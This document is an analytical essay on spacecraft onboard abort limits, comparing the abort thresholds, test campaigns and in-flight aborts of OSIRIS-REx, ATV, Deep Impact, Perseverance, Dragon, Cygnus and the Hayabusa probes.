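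Berry and colleagues chose an onboard threshold of 0.5 per cent to stay well within a safety requirement. That threshold would imply that damage was 200 times as bad as an abort (1 ÷ 0.005 = 200), but this is an inference, as they do not mention comparing the two.

The figure of 200 is also probably too high. It applies only if 0.5 per cent was the limit for a single descent, but Berry and colleagues used 0.5 per cent as the total for the site. A higher onboard limit would imply a lower ratio. A limit of 5 per cent, for example, would make damage only 20 times as bad as an abort.

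The predictions for the two sites allow a rough check of the abort threshold, assuming that damage would end the mission, that an abort would move the attempt to Osprey, and that only the next attempt matters. Under the most favourable assumptions, an undamaged spacecraft would have an 82.3 per cent chance of collecting enough material at Nightingale and a 78.7 per cent chance at Osprey. An abort would therefore lower the chance of success by 3.6 percentage points and damage would lower it by 82.3, a ratio of about 1 to 23. On these figures, aborting is the better choice when the probability of damage is above about 4.4 per cent.

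Counting the delay caused by an abort would raise the threshold, while counting the later work that damage could prevent would lower it. The calculation is crude, but it shows that a mission concerned only with getting its sample could reasonably have accepted much more than a 0.5 per cent risk on a single descent.

The threshold should also change as a mission uses up its options. An abort on the first attempt still leaves a backup site and plenty of time. If the backup site is the last one left and the spacecraft must soon leave for Earth, an abort may mean returning without a sample, so it makes sense to accept more risk. Berry and colleagues made the onboard threshold configurable, so the team could have changed it between attempts.

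### How better navigation reduces both kinds of mistake

Suppose that all the ground beyond a straight line 3 m from the target is hazardous, and that the software predicts the contact point perfectly and aborts only if that point is beyond the line. If the aiming error perpendicular to the line has a sigma of 2 m, the line is 1.5 sigma away and the chance of an abort is 6.7 per cent. If sigma is halved to 1 m, the line is 3 sigma away and the chance falls to 0.13 per cent, about 50 times lower.

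Real predictions contain errors, so the software has to abort even when the predicted point is some distance from the hazard. With a prediction error of 42 cm (one sigma) and an onboard limit of 0.5 per cent, it aborts if the predicted point is within 1.09 m of the hazard. Many of these aborts are false, because the descent would have ended on safe ground. The next table shows what happens when either error is halved.

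| Aiming error (one sigma) | Prediction error (one sigma) | Chance of an abort | Chance of a false abort | Chance of a missed abort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 42 cm | 17% | 10% | 9 in 100,000 |
| 2 m | 21 cm | 11% | 4% | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1 m | 42 cm | 2.8% | 2.5% | 5 in 100,000 |
| 1 m | 21 cm | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1 in 100,000 |

Better predictions let the software abort closer to the hazard without taking more risk, and better aiming keeps the spacecraft away from the hazard. Each improvement reduces both false aborts and missed aborts. At this invented site, better aiming prevents more false aborts than better predictions do, but slightly fewer missed aborts.

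The example also shows that it matters whether "0.5 per cent" refers to the onboard limit or the total risk. In the top row, an onboard limit of 0.5 per cent produces a total risk of about 0.01 per cent. The limit could rise to roughly 20 per cent before the total risk reached 0.5 per cent, and the chance of an abort would fall from 17 to 9 per cent. By the cost rule, a 20 per cent limit would imply that damage was only five times as bad as an abort. The real site had a more complicated pattern of hazards, so we cannot infer the actual onboard limit from these figures. But if the team had applied 0.5 per cent to each descent, it might have rejected Nightingale for having too many aborts.

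### Hazards that the calculation could not include

The calculated probability covered only the hazards on the map, which depended heavily on the estimate that the spacecraft could tip by up to 25 degrees. If it could have tipped by 30 degrees, the dangerous area around every boulder would have been larger, but the software would still have calculated the same low probability. The simulations behind the estimate covered many kinds of surface, but the head still sank unexpectedly deep, which brought the body of the spacecraft half a metre closer to any boulder beside it.

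A hazard map can also exaggerate danger. Walsh and colleagues found that a rock more than 21 cm across overlapped the place where the head touched Bennu. Before arrival, the team had defined rocks of that size as hazards that could stop the head from collecting anything. Their model predicted that the rock would tilt the head and reduce the sample. But pictures taken during contact showed the head apparently lying flat, and it collected more than enough. If the team had added every rock of that size to the hazard map, the software might have aborted a successful attempt.

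Simulations that rely on the hazard map cannot reveal mistakes in it, no matter how many are run. Berry and colleagues used the map both to decide which simulated descents would be waved off and to judge which contacts were unsafe. If the map had missed a boulder, the simulated software would have continued toward it, and the simulation would have counted the contact as safe.

The navigation software and the hazard map also relied on some of the same pictures. This could help, because an error that shifted both the landmarks and the hazards 1 m east would have shifted NFT's estimate of the spacecraft's position equally, and the comparison with the hazard map would still have worked. But if poor lighting had hidden a boulder in those pictures, it could have been missing from both the navigation software and the hazard map.

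Independent measurements can expose some of these shared errors. Getzandanner and colleagues describe how models of Bennu made from pictures differed in scale from models made from laser measurements. The team could not separate the asteroid's size from the spacecraft's distance and the strength of Bennu's gravity using pictures from a single type of orbit, and the laser instrument also had errors. They combined several kinds of data and took extra laser measurements at an angle, which reduced the uncertainty in the scale to about 10 cm. The laser altimeter could check the height of a boulder in the same way.

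## Tests and rehearsals before the authority was used

A spacecraft that can abort an approach can also rehearse it, by flying most of the way and then leaving on purpose. Europe's cargo ship ATV and OSIRIS-REx both did this, so their teams could check the software against the actual space station and asteroid. Deep Impact's impactor and Perseverance would each get only one approach, so their teams had to rely on ground tests, trials elsewhere and simulation.

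### ATV's three weeks of practice

The first ATV, *Jules Verne*, launched on 9 March 2008. According to De Pasquale, it had to demonstrate each function before using it in an operation where the station's safety was at stake. The demonstrations also had to be safe, which largely determined their order.

| Date in 2008 | What ATV did | Ways out it had already demonstrated |
|---|---|---|
| 13 March | Fired the thrusters briefly under the backup computer's control | None |
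| 14 March | Made a full collision avoidance manoeuvre (CAM), far from the station | Brief thruster firing |
| 29 March | Approached to 3,500 m, then left with an Escape burn | CAM; a burn like an Escape |
| 31 March | Practised Retreat and Hold at about 150 m, then approached to 11 m | CAM; Escape |
| 3 April | Docked | CAM; Escape; Retreat; Hold |

The CAM test was risky because it left the ship in survival mode, and ESA reports that recovering it would have been very difficult if anything had gone wrong in that mode. But it was much better to find a flaw in the manoeuvre during a test than 20 m from the station. About 60 controllers watched the test. The ship took less than 75 seconds to turn and steady itself, close to the average in the simulations.

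According to ESA, the test also had to satisfy the agency's partners, who had people in the Toulouse control room for both days of CAM testing. The test showed that the backup computer could take over and fly the ship away, but not that it would recognise a dangerous approach, because the CAM began at a time controllers had announced the day before. ATV's project manager therefore went a little too far in saying afterwards that it was now "completely safe for us to go to the Station".

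The later approaches only partly filled this gap. The team checked whether Flight Control Monitoring, the function that watched the ship's path, was calculating that path correctly. On 29 March its figures agreed with the ground's to within 12 m and 7 cm/s. But De Pasquale writes that the assessment was limited to these calculations. Flying the ship outside its limits near the station to see whether the monitor would react would have been reckless, so evidence of that reaction had to come from ground tests.

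For the approach to 11 m, the team compared the ship's four laser instruments with one another and with a Russian radar. Three agreed, but the main videometer, which was steering the ship, differed by a steady 0.2 degrees. At 12 m, that error amounts to about 4 cm, so it did no harm, but a comparison like this could have exposed a dangerous error.

The last 11 m remained untested until the docking. ATV used the same software modes from its 19 m hold point to contact, so the team assumed that if it flew correctly down to 11 m, it would continue to do so. They also expected the sensors to become more accurate as ATV got closer, so they didn't require it to meet the docking limits that far out. ATV still met them at 12 m, where it was closing at less than 7 cm/s and was less than 10 cm off the centre line, which made the assumption much easier to accept.

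De Pasquale's reports on the two practice approaches are dated the same days as the approaches. Specialists in Toulouse, Houston and Moscow then reviewed the results before the station's managers let the ship continue.

Rehearsing a collision avoidance maneuver is mainly useful for finding mistakes that would make it fail every time, such as a crossed wire or a wrong sign in the software, because a single test is enough to reveal them. A successful test is only weak evidence of how often the maneuver would fail, since one that failed one time in ten would still probably succeed on a single try. Simulations are better at finding rare combinations of small errors.

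### Two descents that stopped short of Bennu

OSIRIS-REx rehearsed its descent twice, on 14 April and 11 August 2020. The first rehearsal continued through the Checkpoint burn, and the second through the lower Matchpoint burn.

Burns and Lauretta report that the team changed the first rehearsal to include the Checkpoint burn and some pictures taken after it. Each thruster burn is slightly imperfect, which makes the spacecraft's estimate of its speed less accurate. NFT, the navigation software, then needs new pictures to correct the estimate before the next burn. A rehearsal that ended before the Checkpoint burn could not have tested this correction. Including the burn also added risk, because it sent the spacecraft toward the surface.

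The team held a formal readiness review and a practice exercise for all operations staff. Outside experts in optical navigation also examined NFT, and the team adopted their recommendations before the first rehearsal.

In April, NFT matched the features in its catalogue and settled on a new estimate after the burn. Its adjustment to the Checkpoint burn moved the path slightly toward the target. NFT predicted that the arm would have touched Bennu 2.6 m from the target if the descent had continued.

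Before the rehearsal, the team had expected 98.3 per cent of attempts to fall inside an ellipse extending up to 6.3 m from its centre. If the errors were equally large in every direction, about half of all attempts would come within 2.6 m. The result was therefore about as good as the team should have expected, and it gave no reason to doubt the error estimates.

However, the 2.6 m figure was predicted rather than measured, because the spacecraft left before its arm touched the surface. The team on Earth reconstructed the spacecraft's path and projected the rest of the descent with realistic errors, but the reconstruction relied on the spacecraft's own pictures. The first direct check of a predicted contact point came in October, when the spacecraft touched Bennu.

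### Why the go decision moved

The mission's leaders originally planned to make the formal "go" decision before the first rehearsal and to set performance limits for each rehearsal in advance. If the spacecraft stayed within the limits in both rehearsals, that decision would also cover the sampling attempt.

This plan required the team to know what good performance looked like. When the team replaced lidar with NFT as the main guidance system, it had to build a new catalogue of surface features. Nobody knew how well the software would perform with that catalogue during a real descent, so any limits set beforehand would have been partly guesswork. The leaders therefore postponed the decision until after the first rehearsal, when they could base the limits on flight data. The readiness review replaced it as the check before the rehearsal.

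The spacecraft had to perform within its expected bounds in a later rehearsal in August, and it did. Without that second check, setting the limits after seeing the first rehearsal's results would have been a serious problem, because such limits are easier to pass. Setting them that way was still better than committing to a sampling attempt before seeing the new system work at all.

Neither rehearsal reached the hazard test at 5 m, so the spacecraft first ran that test in flight on the day it touched Bennu. Until then, the team had tried it only in simulation and on the ground.

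### Deep Impact's 346 test runs

Deep Impact's team spent two years testing the comet encounter. Wissler and colleagues count 346 test runs of the companion spacecraft's part, which took 6,148 hours, or more than eight months.

| Type of test | Cases | Runs | Mandatory cases | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal encounter | 3 | 279 | 3 | 5,160 |
| Encounter with a fault added | 16 | 25 | 8 | 300 |
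| Robustness test | 11 | 35 | 11 | 288 |
| Rehearsal with the flight team | 7 | 7 | 5 | 400 |
| Total | 37 | 346 | 27 | 6,148 |

The three normal cases were the separation and slow-down burn, the final imaging from two hours before impact, and the whole encounter. In the fault tests, engineers caused a failure during a normal run and watched how the system recovered.

For the robustness tests, the team changed important values, such as the amount of dust or the spacecraft's centre of mass, by 3 and 6 sigma in each direction. If errors followed a bell curve, a 6-sigma error would occur only about twice in a billion cases, but testing one is still useful because the team's estimate of sigma could be wrong. If the true spread were twice the estimate, a "6-sigma" test would cover errors of only 3 sigma, which are much more likely.

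Four-fifths of the 346 runs repeated the three normal cases, so the campaign was narrower than the total suggests. The repeats were useful because the flight software and command sequences kept changing, and each change could break something. The 16 fault cases got only 25 runs between them. A fault could occur at any moment, and the right response depended on the time, because the team turned off more of the fault protection as the impact approached. The 16 cases could cover only a small part of the possible combinations of fault and timing.

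Deep Impact's team called its 27 mandatory test cases "incompressible". Normally, if a spacecraft has not passed every test on such a list, the team postpones the event. Deep Impact's encounter with the comet could not be postponed, so the spacecraft had to pass all 27 before then, and it did. In the final runs, the simulated impactor hit the comet even in some cases where equipment performed badly. Most tests took at least 12 hours, and Wissler and colleagues write that the number attempted between launch and encounter overloaded the test benches, the testers and the engineers who reviewed the results.

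### When the tests and the models disagreed

One of two important weaknesses the team admitted was the week of approach before the impactor's release, when both spacecraft were fully powered and its companion took thousands of pictures. The command sequences for this week were too large to test in full. A single test took more than 24 hours and covered only a small fraction of them, so the team ran the critical parts on a test bench and used a computer model to predict the flow of data. Wissler and colleagues say the team tested this phase less than any other critical event.

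The model predicted that the spacecraft would delete four of its 4,389 pictures before sending them to Earth, but in flight it deleted 127. At one point, the sequence had scheduled more data than the radio link could carry, and the next scheduled deletion erased the pictures still waiting to be sent. None of the lost pictures mattered to the mission, but the losses occurred in the phase that the team had tested least.

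The other weakness, which looked more serious, was that the companion's computer on the test benches could not store pictures as fast as the cameras took them. Nearly every bench run lost some of the critical pictures of the impact and crater, and runs on the spacecraft itself before launch had lost pictures too. Software updates helped, and performance seemed adequate in the last two months. But the benches still behaved differently from the models, which showed no such losses. The team decided that the bench hardware did not represent the spacecraft well enough and based its final predictions on the models.

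When the bench tests gave an unfavourable result, the team relied on its model instead. That choice is uncomfortable, because a bench is at least real hardware, while a model contains only what its builders understood. But the team had a reason to distrust the benches, and the flight supported its decision, since the mission lost no critical pictures to the storage problem. About 20 less important pictures were lost when a transmitter failed at a ground station. However, the same kind of modelling had missed the overload during the approach, so one good result does not show that it was generally reliable.

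### Practising on Saturn

During the cruise to the comet, Deep Impact's team tested the navigation software on the Moon and Jupiter. The team also had the spacecraft track Saturn and choose an "impact site" on it. This test combined the real camera, real pointing errors and the flight software in a way that no test bench on the ground could fully reproduce.

Saturn was an easy target in one way because, seen from the inner solar system, it is always almost fully lit and its disc has no large dark areas. The Saturn test could show that the process from picture to aim point worked, but not how well the software handled the shadows on a rugged nucleus.

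The team also flew a practice encounter. The companion carried out the hardest part of its sequence, including a demanding turn just after the planned time of the impact pictures. The pictures then passed through the ground antennas to the archive, and the practice met all its objectives. It could not include the impactor's release, which happens only once and was also the step where the test bench had failed to predict the pointing alarm.

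### Testing a Mars landing on Earth

Engineers like to "test as you fly", which means testing a vehicle the way they will use it. Villar, Giovingo and colleagues (2018) acknowledge in *Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Verification and Validation* that Perseverance's team could not fully do this. No place on Earth has Mars's thin air and weak gravity, and the landing ran from the top of the atmosphere to the ground without a pause.

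The team therefore divided the problem. It tested hardware and software units separately, tested how they worked together, simulated the flight through the atmosphere, and rehearsed the people and procedures. It also drew up an "event tree", a list of everything that had to happen for the landing to succeed. Some items on the tree did not correspond to any written requirement, so the team could have met every requirement and still lost the vehicle.

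For the vision system, Johnson describes three kinds of test:

- Laboratory tests used flight hardware or close copies, and ran complete landing sequences with the rover's other electronics.
- Field tests put a copy of the system above real ground in real sunlight.
- Simulations covered the full range of expected conditions and pushed the system beyond them.

The field tests began on a helicopter. Johnson explains in NASA's *The Perseverance of Testing* that the helicopter could fly over varied terrain but could not descend like a Mars lander. So in 2014 the team flew a prototype twice on Xombie, a small rocket that takes off and lands vertically. During these flights, the vision system calculated a position, and the rocket used the results to change course and avoid hazards. According to JPL's *NASA Flight Program Tests Mars Lander Vision System*, Xombie climbed to 325 m on one flight and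 landed at a target chosen in advance.

The rocket flights were strong evidence that the vision system could guide a vehicle to a landing. Nikolas Trawny, a JPL engineer who worked on the tests, said they "laid pretty much all remaining doubts to rest". But on Mars the system would run from an altitude of about 4 km down to about 2 km, and the flights could not show how well it matched pictures from those heights.

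After NASA accepted the system for the mission, the team returned to helicopter tests, flying a copy of the final system over Death Valley, California, in 2019. JPL's *NASA's Mars 2020 Mission Drops in on Death Valley* (2019) describes a two-person crew flying planned manoeuvres while the system analysed the mountains below. According to Johnson's slides, the field tests were meant to check the team's models and settle "worry beads", presumably specific doubts that engineers kept returning to.

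### Thousands of landings in a computer

No test flight on Earth could combine Mars 2020's parachute, vision system, target selection and rockets in one landing. Burkhart, Aaron and O'Farrell (2018), in *DSENDS Simulation of Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing*, call simulation the only end-to-end representation of the landing other than the landing itself. NASA's *Terrain Relative Navigation* says the team simulated landings "thousands of times".

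The exact number of simulation runs probably matters little. If 1 per cent of landings would fail, 2,000 runs are enough to estimate the failure rate to within about half a percentage point. More runs would make the estimate more precise, but they could not correct a mistake in the model of the parachute or the wind.

NASA's Mars programme guarded against some of these mistakes by requiring at least two complete simulations. NASA's Langley Research Center produced the official results with a program called POST2, and JPL checked them with its own program, DSENDS. Two separately written programs are unlikely to contain the same coding error, but both can give the same wrong answer if they use the same faulty description of the atmosphere.

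Burkhart and colleagues therefore checked each part of the simulation in a different way. Outside experts approved the models of the atmosphere, gravity and terrain, while engineers compared the models of thrusters and sensors with test data. *Assessment of the Mars 2020 Entry, Descent, and Landing Simulation* (Way, Dutta and colleagues, 2022) lists earlier Mars landings that used POST2, from Pathfinder to InSight, and compares its predictions for Perseverance with flight data. Such comparisons are a better reason to trust a simulation than a large number of runs. But the vision system had never been used in a Mars landing before, so that part of the simulation could not be compared with data from an earlier one.

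### Surroundings that nobody had seen

ATV's team had an advantage over the other three teams, which were testing for places they knew only from a distance. Astronauts had lived on the space station for more than seven years, and the second practice approach took ATV to within 11 m of the port where it docked three days later.

Deep Impact's tests varied the dust by 6 sigma, which is a severe test only if the basic dust model is roughly right. The team had designed the shields, which could stop grains up to 2 mm across, around the scientists' "best guess". In the last days before the encounter, Tempel 1 was somewhat more active than expected, with several outbursts that could have disturbed the spacecraft's pointing. The flyby spacecraft came through without major damage, but the tests could not have guaranteed that.

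The air was one of the unknowns in Perseverance's landing. Dutta describes a statistical model of the pressure, density, temperature and winds that the lander could expect in that season, and notes that dust could affect the vision system's pictures. The team could simulate dusty conditions before the landing.

Field tests on Earth could not show how accurate the map of Jezero was. In a field test, engineers can measure the vehicle's position independently and see how wrong the vision system is, but nobody had surveyed Jezero from the ground. JPL's *Landing* argues that Perseverance could not have landed within 5 m of its target unless the map had little local distortion and the sensors were well aligned. This inference is reasonable, but the team could make it only after the landing.

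Rehearsal brought OSIRIS-REx much closer to the real conditions, but it could not show how the ground would respond to contact. The team had also tested the sampling head extensively before launch. Burns and Lauretta write that no rock had wedged the head's flap open in any of those tests, but one did at Bennu. One argument against a second sampling attempt was that the team had no models or test experience of touching the surface with the flap stuck open.

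## Aborts that happened in flight

The best-documented cases of spacecraft reaching an abort limit in flight involve American cargo ships flying to the space station and Japan's two asteroid probes, Hayabusa and Hayabusa2. OSIRIS-REx did not have to wave off at Bennu, and the first ATV performed its collision avoidance manoeuvre only as a test.

### Cargo ships that stopped short of the station

On 22 February 2017, the computers on a SpaceX Dragon cargo ship aborted its approach to the space station after finding an incorrect value in the data on Dragon's position relative to the station, according to NASA's *SpaceX Dragon Rendezvous and Docking Waved Off for Today* (2017). GBH's *SpaceX Cargo Craft Fails To Dock With Space Station, Will Try Again* (2017) reports that the ship was about three-quarters of a mile (1.2 km) away. If it was directly below the station at the time, it was about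 200 m outside the approach ellipsoid.

The error came from outside the ship: according to NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2017), Dragon had received a bad state vector for the station. A state vector is a set of numbers that gives an object's position and velocity at a particular time. Dragon had to steer relative to the station, so an error in the station's position could do as much harm as an error in Dragon's own.

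Dragon left on a "racetrack" path that took it in front of, above and then behind the station, as NASA's *Crew Prepares for U.S. and Russian Space Deliveries* describes. A ship above the station falls behind it, so Dragon could start its approach again. Dragon arrived on its second attempt the next morning, as controllers had planned. The abort delayed the arrival by one day. The astronauts on the American side of the station took that day off and worked on Saturday instead.

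Orbital's Cygnus had a longer delay on its first flight to the station in September 2013. Bergin and Harding (2013), in *Cygnus delays ISS berthing following GPS discrepancy*, report that the ship was about 15 km away when its software rejected GPS data from the station. Cygnus needed the data to work out its relative position.

GPS receivers express the date partly as a week number. Cygnus counted weeks from 1980, while the Japanese equipment that sent it the station's data used a count that restarted from zero in 1999, exactly 1,024 weeks later. Cygnus compared the two times before using the data, and they were almost 20 years apart.

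The engineers didn't find the mismatch in ground tests because they had used the 1980 count in every full test of the rendezvous. Japan's HTV had flown to the station four times with the same equipment, but HTV's software apparently never used the week number. Dragon used different GPS units on the station. The equipment's good record was therefore little evidence that it would work with Cygnus.

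Orbital fixed the fault by changing one instruction to add 1,024 to the week number. It wrote and tested the change within about a day and at first hoped to try again on 24 September, two days after the abort. But Cygnus had to restart its computers to run the new code, and NASA wanted it several hundred miles from the station when it did. A Soyuz was also due to bring a new crew on the 25th. Cowing (2013), in *Cygnus Rendezvous Delayed Until 28 September*, reports that Orbital and NASA decided to wait until the crew had arrived. The partners then settled on 29 September, according to Astronomy. Most of the week's delay came from traffic at the station.

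In September 2025, software on Cygnus XL, a larger version of the ship, cut short two engine burns that were raising its orbit towards the station. The ship was about a day from its planned arrival and had not begun its final approach. NASA reported that an early warning system had shut down the engine because of "a conservative safeguard in the software settings". The ship was otherwise working as intended, and it stayed a safe distance behind the station while engineers planned new burns.

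The later burns went normally, and Cygnus XL arrived on 18 September, one day late. NASA reports that the teams changed the length of the burns but does not mention a change to the safeguard. They may have left it as it was and planned burns that would not trigger it.

### Two retreats from Ryugu

Hayabusa2 reached the asteroid Ryugu in June 2018 and spent most of its time there 20 km away. Murakami (2021), in *Hayabusa2 Mission Event Timeline Document*, lists the "gates" at which people decided whether to continue a descent. A typical low descent had one gate before the spacecraft left its usual position, one at an altitude of 5 km, and one before the final part, which the spacecraft flew by itself. The software could also abort a descent without human approval.

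Hayabusa2 first aborted a descent on 12 September 2018, during a rehearsal meant to go below 30 m. At about 600 m, the lidar stopped measuring the distance to the surface. JAXA's *Regarding Touchdown 1 Rehearsal 1 (TD1-R1)* (2018) gave Ryugu's dark surface as a probable cause. *Hayabusa2 mission status* (Tsuda, Saiki and colleagues, 2020) later confirmed that the lidar's settings did not suit an asteroid with a reflectivity of only 4.5 per cent.

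The spacecraft could not safely go much lower without knowing its height, but it was not in immediate danger. At 10 cm/s, it was 100 minutes from the surface, and a signal took about 17 minutes each way. Controllers would have had time to see the problem and order a retreat themselves.

The team adjusted the lidar, and JAXA (2018) reports no further trouble on the next two descents, which released small landers from about 50 m. The first descent came nine days after the abort. The team repeated the failed rehearsal in mid-October, about a month late. Hayabusa2 first touched Ryugu in February 2019, four months later than planned. The abort contributed little to this delay. The bigger cause was that Ryugu had so many boulders that none of the candidate sites fully met the safety rules.

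The second abort came on 16 May 2019, as Hayabusa2 was descending to drop a target marker, a small reflective ball that its camera could follow during a later landing. The team's aim had proved so accurate that the lidar beam might hit the marker, and the strong reflection could have disrupted the instrument. As a precaution, the team programmed a change in the lidar's sensitivity at 50 m. JAXA's *Asteroid explorer, Hayabusa2, reporter briefing* (2019) explains that noise got into the data during the change and produced an unusually high altitude reading. The software stopped the descent and sent the spacecraft back up.

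This time people on Earth could not have made the decision, because news of the bad reading took more than 15 minutes to reach them. At its existing speed, the spacecraft would have covered the remaining 50 m to the surface in a little over eight minutes.

The team had programmed the camera to photograph the surface if the spacecraft aborted, and it happened to photograph the area around a crater that the mission had made in April. These pictures helped the team choose a new target area there, according to JAXA's *The Pinpoint Touchdown*. After finding a way to change the sensitivity without letting in noise, the team dropped the marker on 30 May, about 3 m from the planned point.

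JAXA expected no delay to the rest of the mission, but Ryugu was moving closer to the Sun, and its surface would be too hot for a landing after the end of July. Hayabusa2 made its second touchdown on 11 July. At two weeks per retry, the schedule had room for only one more abort.

### An abort that another rule blocked

The first Hayabusa had more difficulty at the asteroid Itokawa in November 2005. Before launch, its engineers had ruled out controlling the touchdown remotely because of the signal delay (Kawaguchi, Uo and Hashimoto, 2006), so the spacecraft flew the last hour, from about 500 m, by itself.

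People could still intervene at higher altitudes. During a rehearsal on 4 November, the navigation computer detected data that did not meet its requirements at about 700 m, and the ground sent the abort command. JAXA published *Hayabusa’s Practice Descent (Rehearsal) on November 4th* (2005) the same day, before the team had found the cause.

On 20 November, Hayabusa tried to land and collect a sample. It carried a sensor to detect obstacles under its two solar panels, each about 4.2 m long, because uneven ground could break a panel before the sampling horn reached the surface. According to a description that Lakdawalla (2005) quotes, if the sensor detected an obstacle, the spacecraft would fire four thrusters and leave.

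But a second rule prevented the spacecraft from firing those thrusters if it was tilted too far. JAXA does not give the reason, but a tilted spacecraft would have moved sideways as it climbed. JAXA's *Hayabusa Landed on and Took Off from Itokawa successfully* (2005) reconstructs what happened next:

1. The obstacle sensor detected some kind of reflected light.
2. The software chose to abort and climb away.
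3. The tilt was outside the limit for an ascent, so the software continued the descent instead.
4. The software did not switch on the function that detects contact, so the spacecraft did not fire the projectile that was meant to knock loose a sample.

Hayabusa bounced twice and then sat on Itokawa for about half an hour without sampling the surface, until ground controllers ordered it to take off.

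Both rules were reasonable, but the default action when they conflicted was not. Continuing down was the safer choice for a tilted spacecraft, but since it was going to touch the surface anyway, it might as well have collected a sample, and it needed a way to leave without waiting for Earth. Testing each limit separately would not have revealed this problem, because it appeared only when the spacecraft exceeded both at once.

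The obstacle was probably not real. JAXA found no serious damage after the landing, apart from a heat sensor that needed checking. *The Longest Day of "HAYABUSA"* (Matogawa, 2005) adds that the obstacle sensor had also contributed to an abort in rehearsal, even at its lowest detection setting. But a spacecraft can land beside a real rock without hitting it, so the lack of damage does not prove that the alarm was false.

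After taking off, Hayabusa entered safe mode and drifted as far as 100 km from Itokawa. The team got it back in time to try again on the night of 25 November. This time it kept only three reasons to abort:

- the lidar lost sight of Itokawa;
- two of the four short-range laser beams failed;
- the spacecraft was tilted more than 60 degrees relative to the ground.

The obstacle sensor could no longer stop the descent. When it raised another alarm, Hayabusa continued down, touched the surface for about a second and left as planned. A message on the control room's screen seemed to confirm that the spacecraft had fired its projectiles, and the team celebrated.

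Removing the obstacle limit solved the intended problem, but the sampling probably failed anyway. In December, JAXA's *Status of the Hayabusa* (2005) reported that the record from the firing equipment did not show a successful shot. Hayabusa still returned to Earth in 2010 with tiny grains of dust.

There may also have been reason to stop the same descent. Matogawa mentions that a thruster problem appeared on the way down and that the operation continued on a backup system. Hours after the touchdown the thrusters failed again, and the spacecraft later lost much of its power and its ability to control where it pointed. JAXA suspected that the thrusters were the cause. It is hard to say whether an earlier retreat would have helped, since Hayabusa also needed its thrusters to retreat.

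### Which aborts were false

In five of these cases, a limit stopped a spacecraft without any order from the ground, or left it unable to go on. Whether each abort was false or justified depends on whether it was unsafe to continue:

| Case | What tripped the limit | Was it unsafe to continue? | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cygnus, 2013 | Week numbers 1,024 apart | Yes, since it could not use the station's data | 7 days |
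| Dragon, 2017 | Wrong position or velocity for the station | Yes | 1 day |
| Hayabusa2, 2018 | Lidar lost the surface | Yes, but not urgently | About a month for the rehearsal |
| Hayabusa2, 2019 | Noise in the altitude reading | Probably not | 2 weeks, with no effect on the overall plan |
| Cygnus XL, 2025 | Engine safeguard set conservatively | No | 1 day |

The 2013 Cygnus abort is the most debatable. Cygnus as built had no usable relative position, and a ship in that state should not approach a crewed station. One could still call the abort a false alarm, because both the ship and the station were healthy and a ship that ignored the week number could have used the same data.

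The May 2019 abort is also less clear than it appears in the table. Hayabusa2 was where it should have been, and JAXA found nothing wrong with it afterwards. But the descent could have become dangerous if the software had steered by the false altitude. Ideally, the software would have ignored the bad reading and waited for a better one, but this may not have been practical, depending on how long the noise lasted. JAXA does not report the duration.

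As far as anyone knows, none of the five vehicles was about to hit anything. The three justified aborts all began with missing, wrong or unusable data, so they are good evidence that software can stop an approach when it can no longer determine the vehicle's position. They don't show that it can detect a boulder or a collision course, which was the purpose of the hazard map at Bennu and much of ATV's monitoring.

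Four of the five aborts also happened when a spacecraft was doing something for the first time. Cygnus had never visited the station, and Cygnus XL had never flown. Before its 2018 abort, Hayabusa2 had never been below about 850 m, and before the 2019 one it had never changed its lidar's sensitivity so close to the surface. The exception was Dragon, which was on its tenth regular supply flight. Engineers have to set limits for a first attempt from predictions, so it makes sense to leave time for a retry.

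### Why a false abort is usually cheap

All five missions later completed their planned tasks. The delays ranged from a day to about a month, and some of the lost time did not matter because the teams had other work to do. A collision could have destroyed the spacecraft or killed astronauts. A limit can therefore be worthwhile under the expected-cost rule even if it produces many false aborts for each accident it prevents.

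Trying again soon after an abort depends on having somewhere to wait. Hayabusa2 could climb back to 20 km, and Cygnus XL had enough supplies to stay in orbit for an extended period. The NEAR probe's engine shut down at Eros because a limit was set too low, which was much the same kind of mistake as on Cygnus XL. But NEAR was flying past Eros, so it had to go around the Sun before it could try again, and it entered orbit around the asteroid more than a year late.

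False aborts also have to be fairly rare. Suppose a mission has time for three independent attempts, each with a 10 per cent chance of a false abort. The chance of losing all three to false aborts is 1 in 1,000. If each attempt has a 50 per cent chance of a false abort, the chance of losing all three is 1 in 8.

Real attempts are often not independent. Cygnus would have rejected the station's data every time until somebody changed the software. A retry is useful only if people find the cause first, so the quality of the data the spacecraft sends home after an abort matters as much as its remaining propellant. In all five cases, the software made the vehicle safe, and people then worked out what to change and when to try again.

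False alarms also make people stop trusting the alarm, an effect the table does not include. Suppose one descent in 20 meets a real obstacle, and the sensor always detects it. If the sensor also gives a false alarm on half of the safe descents, only about one alarm in ten is real. If it gives a false alarm on one safe descent in 20, about half of the alarms are real.

Hayabusa's team seems to have been closer to the first situation, and it switched off the obstacle abort. That was reasonable with few chances left, but it removed the protection that the sensor was meant to give the solar panels. Hayabusa2's team could fix its lidar and keep the abort. A false abort does much less harm if it leads a team to improve a sensor setting than if it leads the team to remove a safeguard.

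### What the record leaves out

These cases overrepresent decisions to abort. An abort near the space station interrupts a live broadcast, and the agency has to explain it the same day. When a ship checks its limits and correctly continues, the agency has nothing to announce. News reports therefore include the aborts but not the total number of approaches, which is needed to calculate how often aborts happen.

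Tsuda and colleagues list all of Hayabusa2's major descents, including the uneventful ones, which is unusual. Two of the 18 ended in an abort. With so few descents, the underlying abort rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 35 per cent. That range assumes the descents were alike, but they went to very different heights, and the team fixed the cause of each abort before going on.

Missed aborts are even harder to count. If a spacecraft continues when it should have left and nothing breaks, the result looks like an ordinary success. The team learned of Hayabusa's blocked abort only because the spacecraft had recorded what it was doing. On 21 November, the day after the landing, they still believed that Hayabusa had not touched Itokawa. Over the next few days, the recorded data showed that it had. The evidence was worse after the second landing, because a loss of power might have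 erased the record of whether the projectiles had fired.

The public explanations can also mislead. GBH attributed Dragon's abort to a wrong number in the ship's GPS software, but NASA traced it in a daily report to data sent to the ship. In its briefing on the May 2019 abort, JAXA stressed that the effect of the noise had been hard to predict, but Murakami later logged the cause as a misconfiguration. Anyone who classified these events from the first news reports would probably attribute too many of them to equipment rather than people.

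Official praise does not help much with the sorting either. A NASA commentator said that Dragon "did exactly what it was designed to do", and NASA made a similar comment about Cygnus XL. Both comments were fair, but they do not show whether the limits were well chosen, because software that enforces a bad limit is also doing what it was designed to do.

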